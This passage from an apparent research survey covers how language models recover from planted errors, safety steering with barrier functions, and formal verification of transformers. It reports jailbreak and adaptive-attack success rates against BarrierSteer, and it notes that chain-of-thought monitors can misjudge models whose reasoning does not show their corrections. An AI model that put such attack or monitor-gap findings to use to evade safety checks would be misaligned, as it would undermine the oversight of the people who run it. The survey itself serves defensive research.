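Recovery rates for real models have to be measured by experiment. The cleanest design puts a model in a known bad state, lets it continue and counts how often it returns to a good one. A lower score in long conversations is weaker evidence of poor recovery, because the model may be making more errors, correcting fewer, or both.

### Wrong assumptions in conversations

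*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a simulated user reveal the instructions one piece at a time. In one task, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "3 hours" before the last message has assumed that nothing melts. The right answer is 5 hours, since he gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

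Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The models did almost as well with the pieces in a single bulleted message as with the full instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from lower reliability. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of around 30 points in the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested.

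One follow-up test comes closer to measuring recovery. At the end of the conversation, the user restated every piece of the instruction in one message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it got the same pieces in a new conversation. It had all the information both times, so the 14-point difference must come largely from what was already in its context.

Newer models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop in accuracy, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

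To test how much a model's own replies affect the outcome, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier model reply with "Acknowledged." On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since repeated runs can end differently even at temperature 0. But on 40 Qwen3-14B conversations that had gone badly, blanking the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than regenerating the last answer with the replies left in. Across all the conversations, blanking helped most when the model had to call functions and did harm when it had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

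Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time. At least one of these edits helped in 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, but most edits changed nothing. How recent the reply was hardly mattered, so deleting only the latest reply is a poor repair strategy.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for estimating which of an assistant's interpretations is wrong. Suppose an assistant looking for a flight has noted that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m., fly direct and pay under $300, and the user rejects its suggestion. Two other flights remain. Flight A breaks only the time condition, and flight B breaks only the other two. If each note is right with probability 0.9, the simplest version of Loci gives A a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. A is nine times as likely to be the flight the user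 wants, so the note about time has a 90% chance of being wrong and the other two each have a 10% chance. Loci deletes a note if this chance is high enough, asks the user about it if the chance is moderate, and otherwise keeps it.

After a wrong guess in twenty questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges, compared with 41.8 for starting again. It recovered within the 100-exchange limit in every game. Morosini and colleagues also had the model pick out its own likely errors. With the same repair procedure, Loci's choices led to 41% fewer exchanges than the model's. These results are about as close to measured convergence as the conversation experiments come, but they depend on strong assumptions: a finite list of possible answers that includes the right one, a user whose wishes stay the same, and reliable answers whenever Loci checks a note. Loci's advantage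 also shrinks when lost information is easy to ask for again. In a test on booking dialogues, it needed 2.63 exchanges, compared with 3.17 for starting again.

### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether nine open-weight reasoning models could still reach the correct answer after their reasoning was altered. On problems that all nine had solved, they interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or random characters. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a problem as a success if at least five were correct.

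The models recovered almost every time in most conditions. Early interruptions did more damage than later ones, and larger models coped better. However, recovering from some changes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Accuracy also fell when another model merely paraphrased the reasoning. The paraphrases had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues believe help models correct themselves.

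Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much poorer recovery in an earlier study, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They began a model's reasoning with text about a different question, or with a flawed solution to the right one. Most models could identify the irrelevant text as unhelpful when asked, but tended to continue from it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant opening was short. The two studies' results probably differ because the models that von Recum and colleagues interrupted usually had correct reasoning of their own before the error, while Yang and colleagues' models had only the bad opening.

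Models sometimes recover without visible correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in solutions to school mathematics problems. In 55–78% of cases, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong result in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error within the reasoning in under 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore misjudge many of the R1 models' answers.

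Planted errors may make recovery look easier than it is, because they can land in problems that the model finds easy, whereas natural errors often occur because the problem is too hard for it. When Phan and colleagues did not alter the reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning ended in a wrong result in 17.5% of cases. The model went from a wrong result to a right answer in 1.9% of all cases, so it recovered from about one in nine wrong results. Phan and colleagues call the 1.9% the recovery rate, but most of the cases it is calculated from had no wrong result to recover from. For the other models and a harder set of problems, the share of wrong results that were recovered from was between zero and one in eleven. These figures leave out errors that a model corrected before finishing its reasoning.

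A model that can find an error may still fail to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies detection as the main bottleneck in four open-weight models. Yet those models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was, so better detection alone would leave most of those problems unsolved. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that, among reasoning traces with at least one detected failure, the recovery rate is 39 percentage points higher in those with self-correction. This is only a correlation, and easier problems may make both self-correction and recovery more likely.

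A model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, often contain information about errors that does not appear in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on activations to predict whether reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5. But Yuan and colleagues could not use this signal to correct the errors. Phan and colleagues had more success with a different signal, the average difference in activations between runs where a model recovered from a planted error and ordinary runs. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model better at finding mistakes.

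### Agents that have to undo their actions

To recover, an agent may have to reverse its changes to files and settings as well as correct what it writes. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. They recorded successful runs, kept those that succeeded on every replay, and sent the agent off course partway through. To check whether the agent had recovered, they replayed the rest of the original actions from the state it had reached. If the task still succeeded, the agent must have undone any hidden changes that mattered to the task, such as an altered configuration file.

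The agents rarely returned to an earlier state on their own. Success rose more than tenfold when Bang and colleagues used a dedicated recovery step, which received the earlier screen and a description of the state to restore. This setup removes two of the hardest parts of the problem, noticing that something is wrong and deciding where to return. Bang and colleagues also found that a poor attempt at recovery can derail the task further.

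### Training models to turn back

Developers can teach a model to recover by starting a response with flawed or unsafe text and training the model to continue with a correction or a refusal. They apply the training loss only to the continuation, so the model learns to abandon such text without learning to write it. Ordinary safety training gives little practice at this because its example refusals usually start at the first word of the response.

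*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) adds a special token that lets a model discard what it has written and start again. Training Llama 3 8B to use it cut the share of unsafe responses from 6.1% to 1.5%. For reasoning, von Recum and colleagues cite ScoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's second attempt at a problem. For long conversations, Li and colleagues cite methods that train a model towards the better answers it gives when it receives the whole task in one message.

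Training of this kind can raise the recovery rate, but only testing can measure the increase, and tests cover only the openings someone thought to try. After discarding a bad response, a model can still write another bad one.

### Two tools from control theory

Engineers who design aircraft and robot controllers have mathematical tools for proving that a system stays safe, and researchers have begun applying two of them to language models.

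A backward reachable set contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. If F is the set of failure states and T is a time limit, it is

B = {z₀ : for every sequence of control actions, z_τ is in F at some time τ ≤ T}

A car travelling towards a wall at 100 km/h is in this set if the wall is five metres away, because no braking or steering can prevent the crash, but not if the wall is 200 metres away. Control theorists also call this set a backward reachable tube, because the definition covers failure at any time up to T.

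A barrier function b gives each state h a score that is non-negative while the system is safe. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

rate of change of b(h) ≥ −α b(h)

where α is a positive constant. With a score of 1 and α = 0.01, the score may fall by at most 0.01 per unit of time. As it approaches zero, the permitted fall shrinks to nothing, so the score never becomes negative. If it is already negative, the condition forces it to rise. One inequality therefore gives closure and a form of convergence, in which the system approaches the safe set but may take forever to reach it.

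### Predicting failure from activations

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat a model's activations as the state. For each token they take the activations at layer 20, zₜ, and use a separate classifier to estimate the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The score is

ℓ(zₜ) = 0.5 − c

and a score of zero or less counts as failure. The value of a state is the lowest score from that token to the end of the response:

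V(zₜ) = min ℓ(z_τ), for τ from t to T

If the scores of four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, their values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1. Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network to predict the value from the activations alone, so the network can give a warning at the first token, two tokens before the failure. A simpler version of their method labels every token with the final score, 0.1, and would classify this response as harmless.

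On Llama 2 7B, the method's main version flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive and 25% of those that did not. Across five models, the first correct warning came, on average, between the 7th and 12th token. When the predicted value falls below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, this made 54–85% of responses acceptable, depending on the model.

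The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results, so these percentages measure success only by that classifier's criteria. Some steered responses were inoffensive but made little sense. One included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

The learned value also differs from the formal definition. Membership of B means that no action can prevent failure, but Karnik and Bansal's network is trained to predict what happens under greedy decoding if nobody intervenes. In the car example, it would flag the car at 200 metres because the car will crash if the driver does nothing. Such a flag is useful as a warning, and steering can work only because failure is still avoidable at that point.

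Another gap is that zₜ is only part of the model's state. The next token also depends on activations stored for earlier tokens and at other layers. Two texts could therefore share zₜ but continue differently, and no function of zₜ alone would then predict both outcomes correctly.

### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that learns barrier functions from the activations of safe and unsafe responses. Every token in an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, including any harmless words at the start. Small neural networks learn to give safe examples non-negative scores and unsafe examples a negative score on at least one barrier.

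During generation, BarrierSteer acts when a new token's score is negative. It treats the change in activations from one token to the next as the controller's action, and finds the smallest adjustment to that change that satisfies the barrier condition. For example, a made-up model might have two activations, with the first as the barrier score and α set to 0.01. If the activations were (0.5, 1) for the previous token and are (−1, 2) for the new one, the change is (−1.5, 1). The new score is −1, so the condition requires the first activation to increase by at least 0.01 from its previous value. The smallest adjustment makes the change (0.01, 1), which gives steered activations of (0.51, 2). The score is positive again, and the second activation stays at its new value of 2.

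Several barriers, for example one for each kind of harm, can be combined into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

The combined score is never higher than the lowest individual score, so if it is non-negative, every individual score is too. For individual scores of 0.2 and 0.5 and κ = 10, the combined score is about 0.195. Because the adjustment has an explicit formula, steering takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that searches for the adjustment step by step.

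Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer against nine known attacks and against an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. The training data included the nine attacks, though with different harmful requests, but not the adaptive one. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
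|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

Refusals of harmless questions rose by at most four percentage points. Mathematics scores barely changed on three of the models, but on Qwen2 1.5B they fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods caused almost the same drop, and weaker steering did not prevent it, so the cause may be something these methods share.

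In another test, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. The undefended Qwen2 1.5B gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

### Where the proof stops

Tran and colleagues prove that each adjustment satisfies the barrier condition for the combined score. Activations in the learned safe set therefore stay there, and activations outside it move towards it, provided they change smoothly and as the steering rule prescribes. In a real model, the network computes the next token's activations by processing the whole text again, and they can jump. The rule also relies on the barrier's slope at a single point, which may predict the score poorly after a large jump.

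The guaranteed return can also be slow. With α = 0.01, the value used in the main tests, the condition requires a negative score to move only about 1% closer to zero with each token once the model is outside the safe set. Halving the violation could take 69 tokens, and a short response would end before then.

The generated text could still be unsafe even if the activations behaved exactly as the theorem assumes. The barrier is a learned classifier, and it can give a non-negative score to activations that lead to a harmful response. BarrierSteer would then do nothing, and the theorem would still be true. Later layers also have to turn the steered activations into token probabilities, and under plain sampling every token keeps some chance of appearing. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to activations "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

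An approximate barrier may still be useful. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that robots have separate safety layers because even good controllers fail in rare situations. In their system, a second model checks each proposed response against written rules and can block, regenerate or redirect it. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. The system offers no absolute guarantee, but they argue that separating the rules from the model lets people set approximate limits on its behaviour and audit them systematically.

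BarrierSteer's results support this argument for attacks like those in its training data. Its steering rule also helps. When Tran and colleagues used the same learned barriers only to decide when to apply older steering methods, which push activations in a fixed direction, the attacks succeeded much more often. Control theory has therefore provided a better way to steer, though not a guarantee about the text.

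The argument is weaker against an attacker who can adapt. Stronger steering helps, but it makes the model much less useful. With α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time on Qwen2 1.5B, but the model refused 77% of harmless test questions, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. An operator who uses such a barrier has to rely on measured failure rates and measure them again whenever attackers find a new method.

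## Proving a property for every input

A guarantee that holds for every input would cover prompts nobody has thought of yet, so an operator would not have to measure failure rates again after every new attack. Theorists have studied how hard it is to prove such a guarantee for transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

### Turning a violation into a search

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which are transformers that read a text and accept or reject it instead of writing more text. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

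A violation of correct rejection fits this form. Suppose a prompt consists of any document followed by the statements that a shop is open on Sundays and that it is not. These statements conflict whatever the document contains, so the model should flag every such prompt. An encoder can add the two statements to a document, run the model, and accept if the model flags nothing. Any document it accepts is a counterexample, and if it accepts none, the model always flags this conflict. Finding false flags requires an encoder that accepts consistent inputs that the model flags. This encoder must recognise consistent inputs by itself, for instance by unit propagation.

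Checking consistency across conversations requires running two copies of the model side by side on the same document, which is Clarkson and Schneider's method. One copy answers whether the shop is open on Sundays, the other answers whether it is not open, and the combined encoder accepts if the two answers are the same and therefore contradictory. For paraphrases, one can treat the model with each wording as a separate encoder and check whether the two accept exactly the same documents.

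Recovery is harder to express because one pass through the network produces only the next token. A violation is a starting state from which the model never gets back to a legitimate one, so the verifier has to consider a whole run. If the specification sets a deadline, the run has a fixed length and the verifier can treat it as one very deep network. A deadline of 20 replies with 200 tokens each would chain together 4,000 copies of the model. Without a deadline or any limit on the length of the text, the problem can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, because transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang et al., 2025) proves this for standard attention. A finite context window rules out this case but still leaves an enormous number of starting states.

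### How hard the search is

The difficulty comes largely from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key at every other position. Each comparison gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the position receives a weighted average of information from the others. Sälzer and colleagues replace softmax with hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest score. Their main results are:

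| Encoders | Texts | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|---|
| idealised, exact numbers | any length | undecidable |
| idealised, precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length | any length | undecidable |
| idealised | limited length, limit written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| idealised | limited length, limit written in binary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| fixed-width arithmetic | any length | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

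A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, since a program can try every text within the limit. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description, so it matters whether the limit is written in tally marks or binary digits. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 tally marks but only ten binary digits. When the limit is in binary, an accepted text can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely conjectured.

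Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so an encoder has finitely many values to work with and cannot tell all the positions in a very long text apart. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such an encoder accepts an extremely long text, it also accepts a shorter text made by cutting pieces out. A program searching for an accepted text therefore has to check only texts up to a certain length, although that length can be exponential in the size of the encoder.

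Their proof of undecidability uses a puzzle about tiles. The puzzle provides a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The player has to fill a staircase of any height, in which each row is one tile longer than the row before. A row can record the memory of a computer at one moment, and the rules can force the next row to record the following moment. Some puzzles therefore have a solution only if a certain program stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program. To present a solution to an encoder, one writes the tiles row by row as a text, such as ABCCAB:

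| Row | Tiles | Positions in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B C | 2–3 |
| 3 | C A B | 4–6 |

The encoder's first two layers compute the row and column of each tile. The third layer looks up the tiles before and after it, and the tile in the same column of the next row. For a tile in row 2, that last tile is two positions further on, so the C at position 3 has to fit the A at position 5. Small networks check these neighbours against the rules, and a fourth layer collects any violations. The encoder accepts exactly the valid solutions, so a program that solved the satisfiability problem could also solve every tile puzzle.

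This construction depends on hardmax, and the paper leaves open whether softmax would make the problem easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem remains undecidable for softmax encoders with just two attention layers and no information about word order. These encoders count tokens and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, an encoder testing a² = 2b² + 1 could accept a text with three a's and two b's. An encoder accepts some text exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

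*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies encoders in which each position receives information from only one other. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so on some encoders every algorithm needs an amount of memory exponential in the encoder's size. Deciding whether two encoders accept the same texts, as in the paraphrase test, is equally hard. Both problems are this hard because small encoders can count extremely high. For every n, there is an encoder of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which for n = 6 is about 18 billion billion. Switching to state space models, an alternative to transformers, does not obviously help. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds that deciding whether such a model accepts any text is also undecidable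 in general.

### What the hardness results leave open

A deployed model has a finite context window and fixed-width numbers, so undecidability doesn't apply, and in principle someone could check a property by running the model on every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 inputs of just 20 tokens. Checking them at a trillion per second would take about 10^82 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

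The theorems also describe the worst case over a class of models, so a particular model may still have a short proof. For example, a network that ignores its input and flags everything is easy to analyse, however large it is. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, identify a more interesting class with efficient proofs. They ask whether any prompt of limited length makes a model reveal protected content, but their definition of a leak allows any fast test of the output, so the results also apply to properties other than secrecy.

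In the simplest model of this kind, a single attention head reads the whole text, and the answer depends on whether a weighted average plus a constant β is positive:

(b₁v₁ + … + bₙvₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ) + β > 0

The weight bᵢ is always positive, and both it and the value vᵢ depend only on the token at position i. Multiplying by the sum of the weights turns the condition into

b₁(v₁ + β) + … + bₙ(vₙ + β) > 0

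Each term now depends on one token, so a verifier can find the largest possible total by choosing the best token at each position separately. For 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, this takes a million evaluations instead of 10^94. Feng and Stiller extend the method to models with earlier layers in which each token interacts only with a few neighbours. With two layers of global attention, however, a token's contribution can depend on all the others, and certification becomes co-NP-complete. Modern language models typically have dozens of layers, many with global attention.

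One fixed model can be hard to verify too. Feng and Stiller construct an idealised decoder, a transformer that writes text, for which certification is co-NP-complete as the prompts and responses get longer. They designed this decoder to evaluate logical formulas, so the result is little guide to how hard an ordinary trained model is to verify. Sampled decoding makes the general problem harder still, because the verifier has to bound a probability for every prompt, and computing that probability exactly can be intractable even for one.

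Wadhwa and colleagues, who verify responses to one prompt at a time, describe a general view that language models are too large for sound verification to be feasible. The hardness theorems do not rule out verifiers that are sound but incomplete, and researchers have built several for small transformers.

### Bounds on attention

Bound propagation is the usual way to compute an outer estimate of a network's outputs. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The verifier starts with a range for each of these numbers and computes the ranges of all later values layer by layer.

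Attention makes such proofs difficult because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. For example, a toy classifier might read two words, one contributing +1 to its output and the other −1, with a positive output meaning a favourable review. The favourable word has a fixed attention score of 1.5. The unfavourable word has a score of q × k, where q = 1 + x, k = 1 − x, and x is a change to the embedding of between −0.5 and 0.5. The unfavourable word's score therefore equals 1 − x², which never exceeds 1.

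The simplest verifier forgets that q and k both depend on x. It notes that each lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and concludes that their product could be as high as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A better one uses a linear bound. Since q is at least 0.5 and k is at most 1.5, (q − 0.5)(1.5 − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying this out gives

q × k ≤ 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75 = 1.25 + x

By the same argument with q and k exchanged, the product is at most 1.25 − x. Each bound alone allows a score of 1.75, but their average is 1.25 for every x. The choice of bound decides whether the proof succeeds:

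| Bound on the score | Highest score | Highest weight on the unfavourable word | Lowest output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate ranges | 2.25 | 68% | −0.36 | unknown |
| one linear bound | 1.75 | 56% | −0.12 | unknown |
| average of both | 1.25 | 44% | 0.12 | proved |
| exact | 1.00 | 38% | 0.24 | true |

A real attention layer contains many such products, and a loose range in one layer makes the ranges in later layers looser. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore lets the verifier mix the two linear bounds in any proportion for each product. Every mixture is sound, so an optimiser can search for the proportions that make the proof succeed. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, the largest change to a word that this method could verify was up to 3.6 times as large as with an earlier method that always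 uses the same linear bound. The gain was small for one-layer models. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its tighter bounds help more in deeper networks.

### The largest models so far

Liu and colleagues' models had between one and six layers and included a four-layer version of TinyBERT, a small language model. Only one word in each sentence could change. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, using two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. On the version with 355 million parameters, they certified in 41% of cases that small changes would not alter which token receives the most attention in the second layer. The largest model whose final output they verified has 124 million parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, which Li and colleagues tested for consistency, is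 more than 200 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues keep each product as a quadratic expression in the input instead of replacing it with a linear bound. In the toy classifier, this gives the exact maximum of 1. Repeating it across many layers would produce too many terms, so they approximate the earlier layers with a single linear function and add an allowance for the error. On the 124-million-parameter model, they tested whether small changes to every embedding in a prompt could alter the most likely next token. The method certified that the top token would stay first among the 20 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and first among the whole vocabulary in 20 of the 50.

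These certificates are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error by sampling, which can miss the point where the error is largest. They multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 2 and describe their certified results as sound. A search through 450 cases found no counterexample. They also give a formula that bounds the error rigorously, though the sampled estimate is much tighter.

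All of this work concerns whether small changes to an input leave the answer the same. None of it proves that a model rejects contradictions, gives consistent answers or recovers from errors.

### What a ball around a word contains

These proofs measure changes to the input as distances between embeddings. A verifier considers every list of numbers within a certain distance of a word's embedding, a region called a ball. Words are isolated points in this space, so most points in a ball correspond to no word.

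Zhang and colleagues found that the radius of their balls was only 3–7% of the smallest change that would replace one token with another, so the ball around a sentence contains no other sentence. The proof covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but someone who can only type text can reach just one of them, which a single run of the model would test.

The guarantee could still be useful if an attacker can alter embeddings directly, or if rounding changes them slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that it can also address concerns about synonyms, but it covers only synonyms whose embeddings are inside the ball. For example, a proof that tiny changes to the embedding of "film" don't affect a classifier's output might not cover "movie".

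Zhang and colleagues also tried a much larger region that contains five paraphrases of a sentence and mixtures of their embeddings. On BERT-tiny, a very small encoder, they could certify some features of how the first layer distributes attention for every input in this region. However, the five paraphrases are the only sentences known to be in the region, and running the model on each would check them. For a finite list of sentences, checking each one is often more direct. If a sentence has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, it has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, which is feasible to check for a small model.

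### Proofs built on an explanation

Bound propagation does not require understanding how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an understanding to shorten the proof. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of K numbers. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, a brute-force proof requires running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

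Suppose, however, that the attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. The score of a number depends only on that number and on the last one in the list, which supplies the query. A verifier can therefore compare scores for every combination of a last number, a larger number and a smaller number, which takes at most 64³ comparisons, or about 262,000. It must also check that the copying works. The number of score comparisons stays the same for longer lists, even though there are about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers.

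As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof. Researchers can therefore use the method to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that does so. A bound of 95% would prove that the model is right on at least 95% of inputs, but not which ones. Only a bound of 100% would guarantee a correct answer on every input.

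The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small leftover effects of the weights that follow no describable pattern. A proof must assume that they all add up in the wrong direction. If there are 100 such effects of size 0.1, the total error is 10 in the worst case, but typically about 1 if their signs are random. A network whose correct answer leads by 5 would then almost always be right, but the proof would fail. These errors also compound, and the models in the study lacked several standard parts of a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

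Researchers can also rebuild a network so that its mechanism is easy to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Attempts to find a small, exact mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model nearly succeeded. One candidate circuit, a part of the network with 17 connections, was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. Somani then replaced the relevant attention with a short program that chooses positions by fixed rules, and adjusted only the parts attached to it.

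The result was a circuit with three connections and a proof in exact arithmetic that it chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on each prompt would show the same thing. The proof also establishes that the choice stays the same when each number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01, which no finite set of runs could show. The proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit and the listed prompts, and a solver found a failure on an input outside the list.

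### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and agents at Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups.

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of finding proofs about models. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so people can use an agent's proof without trusting the agent. Agents might devise tighter bounds for attention or prove that a verifier's code is correct. They might also work out the mechanisms that compact proofs depend on, which may be their most valuable contribution because people understand so few of these mechanisms.

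But a better proof writer cannot make the shortest proof shorter. Mathematicians had already proved both of those theorems, and the agents had to turn the arguments into a form that a computer could check. A claim about a language model involves billions of trained weights, and the arithmetic itself may be the simplest reason it is true. Feng and Stiller show that if every model meeting its specification had a short certificate that a sound verifier could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right to doubt it, some true claims about models have only very long certificates, whatever kind of certificate is used. This is again a worst-case result, and nobody knows how many trained models it affects.

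Specifying the property is a separate problem from proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. No comparable formula defines when the premises of an ordinary English prompt conflict. An AI can propose one, but a person still has to catch mistakes, such as a rule that treats every child as a dependent.

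## Bounding the probability of a failure for one prompt

A verifier has much less to check if it considers only one prompt. The model's possible responses to that prompt form a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token with the probability the model gives it, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text at its end. In terms of the Markov chain of texts, the verifier follows the chain from a single starting state for a limited number of steps.

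The tree is still too large to search completely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it contains about 10^150 responses of 32 tokens. But a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each step. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) found that the three most likely tokens in Google's Gemma models had a combined probability of more than 90% on average across 153 prompts. A search that starts with the most likely texts can therefore cover much of the probability fairly quickly, and the total probability of the unexplored texts is known.

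### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, takes a model, a prompt and an oracle, which is a test that judges a finished response. The oracle can be a search for a forbidden word, a program that analyses code or a trained classifier, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same text. An earlier version also required that no continuation could repair a violation, but the November 2026 version accepts any oracle that meets the same-verdict condition.

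BEAVER stores the part of the tree it has explored in a token trie, a data structure in which texts with the same beginning share a path. The explored paths end at the frontier, which contains finished responses that satisfy the oracle, finished responses that violate it, and unresolved texts, which are either unfinished or not yet checked. At every step, BEAVER picks the unresolved text with the highest probability. If that text is finished, the oracle checks it. If not, BEAVER runs the model on it once (a forward pass) and adds a branch for every possible next token.

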